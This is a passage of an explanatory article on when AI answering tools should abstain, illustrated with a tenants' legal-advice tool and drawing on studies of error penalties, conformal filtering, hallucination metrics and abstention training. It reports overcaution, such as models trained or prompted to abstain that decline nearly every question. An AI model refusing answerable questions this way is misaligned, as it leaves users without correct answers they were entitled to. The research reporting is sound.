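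Accuracy among the answers given doesn't measure how many correct answers the tool withheld. Zong and colleagues therefore require a model to give its best guess after each abstention, then compute the share of wrong answers it had withheld and the share of correct answers it had not. By withholding its 300 doubtful answers, tool B avoids 129 of 150 errors (86%) and still gives 679 of 850 correct answers (80%).

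Telling a model to decline when it is uncertain can make it withhold many correct answers. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reply "I don't know" when uncertain about questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The error rate among the answers it gave fell from 53% to 22%, but it answered only 29% of the questions and withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. The same instruction made a small Llama model decline 99.8% of the questions. When software instead withheld the answers in which GPT-5 mini stated the least confidence, keeping 56% of all answers, only 18% of the correct answers were lost, though 32% of the answers given were wrong.

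### Between a full answer and silence

A tool has several options besides answering in full and declining to answer. Suppose it gives "60 days" a 58% chance of being right and "90 days" a 38% chance, and the penalty for an error is 3.

Instead of declining, a tool can give a less specific answer. "The notice period is 60 or 90 days, depending on your tenancy" has a 96% chance of covering the correct period. If this answer gains half a point when right and loses three points when wrong, it scores $0.96 \times 0.5 - 0.04 \times 3 = 0.36$ on average, while "60 days" loses 0.68 and declining scores zero. For a tenant whose landlord gave 30 days' notice, the vaguer answer may be as good as the exact one, because 30 days would be too short either way.

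A tool that gives a partial answer should state what it leaves out. If it tells a tenant only that notice must be in writing, the tenant may assume that the law sets no minimum period.

Asking whether the tenancy is monthly or yearly can also help. If the reply raises the chance of a correct answer to 90%, answering is worth 0.6 points, minus a deduction for the inconvenience of the extra question. If neither the reply nor another search settles the matter, the tool can pass the question to a volunteer, along with the passages it found and an explanation of what is missing.

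Benchmarks rarely give credit for abstentions or partial answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) proposes that leaderboards count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, but leaves partial answers as an open problem for long-form and interactive tools. A developer who trains only for such a score would have little reason to teach a model to give a partial answer such as "60 or 90 days".

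### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

Software can also shorten answers automatically. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that set the cut-off so that the shortened answers meet a stated error rate.

Suppose the association wants at least 90% of its answers to contain no false claim. The software gives a confidence score to every claim in 99 past answers, and lawyers mark each claim true or false. For each answer, the software records the highest score given to a false claim, or zero if every claim was true. Deleting all claims at or below that score would have left only true ones. The software then sorts the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the tool will delete every claim scoring 0.85 or less from future answers. It would keep "The notice must be in writing", which scored 0.97, but delete "60 days", which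 scored 0.58.

To see why this works, consider the next tenant's answer. It also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which one it is. If the question comes from the same source as the 99 graded ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is thus at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the cut-off, in which case the software deletes every false claim. In general, with $n$ graded answers and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the noted score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and

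$$\Pr(\text{no false claim remains}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, but bad scores make the answers less useful. If false claims often score 0.99, the cut-off rises to 0.99 and the software deletes almost every claim. Even an empty answer satisfies the guarantee, because it contains no false claims.

The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the graded ones. If parliament changes the notice period, the 99 old answers no longer represent what tenants will ask, and the failure rate can exceed 10% without any visible sign. The guarantee is also an average over tenants, so it can fail for those with yearly leases while holding overall. It is an average over possible sets of graded answers too, so with one particular set of 99, the true success rate could easily be 86% or 94%.

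Zong and colleagues describe a related guarantee for whole answers. Their rule sets a confidence cut-off that keeps the error rate among displayed answers below a chosen limit.

### Telling the model what an error costs

A model can apply the threshold rule only if it is given the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call a test question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions will count. They tested open-rubric questions on the same four leading models as in their test of ordinary scoring, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They added to each question a statement of the credit for abstaining, equivalent to an error penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9.

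One experiment tested whether open rubrics, which state the penalty for wrong answers, would reward a model for answering twice and abstaining if its answers disagree. This check had lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points under ordinary scoring, but it raised every model's score when the penalty was stated.

| | No penalty | No penalty, with the check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with the check |
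|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The instructions for the "no penalty" column told the models never to abstain, so the check was changed to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains in that column show that a second look helps when a model can't abstain, but they come from a different procedure than the one ordinary scoring had penalized.

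Stating the penalty also changed the models' behaviour without any check. When the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models, Grok 4 scored 0.02 and GPT-5 scored 0.05. When the question stated the rule, they scored 0.22 and 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more often when told to guess, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Among smaller models, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini by 21.8% to 20.2% when both were told that errors carried no penalty.

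The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something, but the operator of a tool can state one for them. The tenants' association could add a standing instruction to give a notice period only if the tool is more than 75% likely to be right, though the negative scores suggest that the association should not rely on the instruction alone.

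### How often models guess

The most widely quoted figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

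$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly correct answers} + \text{abstentions}}.$$

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported this rate as 51% for the first GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

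The formula behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the figure is not the share of its answers that are false.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool D | 900 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| Tool E | 300 | 70 | 630 | 10% | 19% |

Tool E has a much lower hallucination rate, yet a user who reads one of its answers is more than three times as likely to be misled.

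Real models show the same pattern. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones, with about 22% of all questions answered wrongly and 16% correctly. GPT-5, with 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, was wrong on about 49%. Among newer models, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% accuracy and a score of 43 on its main index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. That implies wrong answers to about 24% of the questions and a hallucination rate of about 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the same page, at 1%. A model can get such a rate by declining nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, even if it then answers very few.

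The index avoids this problem but fixes the penalty for an error at 1. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's score works out to about −6. If the penalty were 3, Opus would score about −58 and Haiku about −50, so Haiku would rank above Opus, and a model that always abstained would beat both. Jackson and colleagues note that even with a penalty of 1, a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

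Companies also publish hallucination rates that are not comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51% for the same model. A hallucination rate is of little use unless the publisher also states which questions and denominator it used. The AA-Omniscience questions are deliberately hard, so the tenants' tool, which can search the statute, would have quite different figures.

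### Training a model to abstain

Developers can build the threshold rule into training by scoring a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. In practice, this can teach a model to abstain on every question.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in Llama 3.1 8B. The training software samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many of the groups with mixed results contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, abstentions always score above average, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer correctly. With the smallest batches of training questions, the model soon declined every question. Learning then stopped because all responses in a group earned the same reward.

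The remedy treats a question as solvable if at least one of the model's sampled responses is correct. Training penalizes abstention as heavily as an error on solvable questions and rewards abstention on the others. In the first stage, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model keeps trying to answer. The table gives the results on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries.

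| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed reward for abstention | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that balances correct answers against errors. Under the threshold rule, its advantage is less clear. Compared with the fixed reward, KARL gives 78 more correct answers per 1,000 questions and 52 more wrong ones, so it is better only if an error counts for less than 1.5 times as much as a correct answer. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, it gives 136 fewer correct answers and 270 fewer wrong ones, so it is better if an error counts for more than about half as much as a correct answer. KARL therefore suits a fairly narrow range of uses, which probably doesn't include a tool for tenants. The reason may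 be how it defines "solvable". If the software samples eight responses, a question that the model gets right a quarter of the time counts as solvable in 90% of cases, and training then pushes the model to answer it.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on medical exam questions. With a reward of +0.3, a model with 2 billion parameters answered "I don't know" to every question. With the same reward, a model with 4 billion parameters gave fewer wrong answers (10.3%, down from 32.5%) but also fewer correct ones (48.0%, down from 67.5%). That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but the test had only around 100 questions, so the figures are rough. On mathematics problems, the smaller model almost never abstained at the start, so there were almost no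 abstentions to reward, and by the end of training it never abstained.

A fixed reward also builds a single threshold into the model. A developer would prefer one model that accepts any threshold in its instructions, but when Wu and colleagues tried to train one with random thresholds, it barely responded to them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause. The usual algorithm takes the rewards for a group of answers, subtracts their average from each, and divides by their standard deviation. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, the rewards are +1 and −1 at a penalty of 1, and +1 and −9 at a penalty of 9. Both cases become +1 and −1 after the division, so the size of the penalty is lost.

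He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties, which would otherwise have made training unstable. Their 4-billion-parameter model then followed the instructions. When they raised the requested accuracy from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

The 81% is still below the requested 90%, and it is an average over subjects with very different results. The model met every target on school mathematics but missed the targets by an average of 38 percentage points on short factual questions, of which it could answer under 5% correctly. This was its worst result, on the kind of question where a tool's maker would most want the threshold to work. Training a model to state its confidence and having software apply the threshold did about as well overall,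 scoring slightly better with the small model and slightly worse with a larger one.

Other training can undo some of this. Ravikumar cites AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets on which training for step-by-step reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at abstaining.

### Do models act on the confidence they state?

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act cautiously when they report low confidence, such as 40%. Each prompt stated a penalty for a wrong answer, between 0.1 and 100. The model chose whether to answer or abstain, and was asked how confident it was. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of the ten models got most questions wrong. Telling the models to base the decision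 on their confidence made almost no difference.

This seems to conflict with the open-rubric experiment, in which abstention rose with the threshold. The wording may explain part of the difference. Kalai and colleagues mostly stated the credit for abstaining, and "75% credit" gives the threshold directly, while a model told that the penalty for an error is 3 points has to calculate it. Zong and colleagues similarly found that, with GPT-5 mini, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 100 left the error rate among its answers at about 42%, but raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut it to 28.5%. However, Kalai and colleagues got similar results with both wordings in a small trial, and the two main experiments also used different models and questions, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to wording.

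Wang and colleagues then had software decide whether to answer by applying the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the results of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. Both were still below zero, the score for never answering. The remaining losses come from the stated confidence itself, although the researchers emphasize that models fail to use their own uncertainty estimates. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 0.50, and no decision rule can make up for that.

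Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, studied actions other than abstaining. They asked seven models for the probability of future events, then had them bet on the same events at a prediction market's odds. A model that gives an event 80% when the market gives it 60% should bet that it will happen. No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often did so less than half the time. Most of the models had bet correctly on a coin toss, so they could do the task. A model might sensibly move towards the market's estimate after seeing it, but that would justify a smaller bet, not a bet on the opposite side.

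In a second experiment, closer to what AI agents do, the models could use a search tool that always returned the correct answer, but they were told to use it only when unsure. The models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but the link was moderate for most models and close to zero for some. A model's calibration on the questions barely predicted whether it acted consistently with its confidence. All seven models are now old, and newer agents may do better.

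Kumaran's experiments, by contrast, found that stated confidence predicts quite well whether a model will commit to an answer. The findings are consistent if a model ranks its answers by confidence but doesn't move its cut-off when the stakes change. In that case the association should apply the cut-off in its own software, which can estimate the confidence, correct the estimate using graded answers, compare it with the cut-off and then show the answer, search again or call a volunteer.

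### What abstention costs

Every useful threshold withholds some correct answers. If tool B declines its 300 doubtful questions, it avoids 129 errors and gives up 171 correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, declining gains the tool $129 \times 3 - 171 = 216$ points. If an error loses only 1 point, declining loses it 42 points.

A volunteer who needs ten minutes per question would take 50 hours to handle all 300. An association with 20 hours to spare can handle 120 of them and has to decide what to do with the other 180. It could reserve the volunteer for questions where an error would do serious harm, such as those about eviction, and give vaguer answers to the rest. Waiting for the volunteer can also hurt tenants, because an answer that arrives after a tenant's deadline is useless.

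Abstention may burden some users more than others. If the tool has fewer good documents in Polish, it will decline more questions from Polish speakers, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Ravikumar observes that, of four recent efforts to reform how benchmarks treat abstention, none checks whether abstention rates differ between groups of users. The association can count the tool's abstentions by language and type of tenancy, and add documents where the tool abstains most often.

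The hardest drawback to measure is that people may take their questions to a tool that always answers. Suppose all 300 tenants whose questions tool B declines to answer ask a general chatbot, which guesses and is right 57% of the time. They get the same 129 errors, and the gain of 216 points disappears. The association also loses the chance to attach a warning. If only a third of them do this, two thirds of the gain remains, provided the others lose nothing by waiting or asking someone else.

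In the film-question studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could consult an AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", even when a wrong answer cost them money. This gives some reason for concern that users will leave a tool that often declines to answer for one that answers more often, but measuring how many would leave requires following real users over time. The association can at least make leaving less attractive. A tenant who is told only "I can't answer that" has good reason to try elsewhere. A fuller reply leaves much less reason, provided that its last clause is true: "The notice must be in writing. I could not confirm whether you are due 60 or 90 days, but a volunteer can tell you by tomorrow, and you don't have to agree to anything before then."
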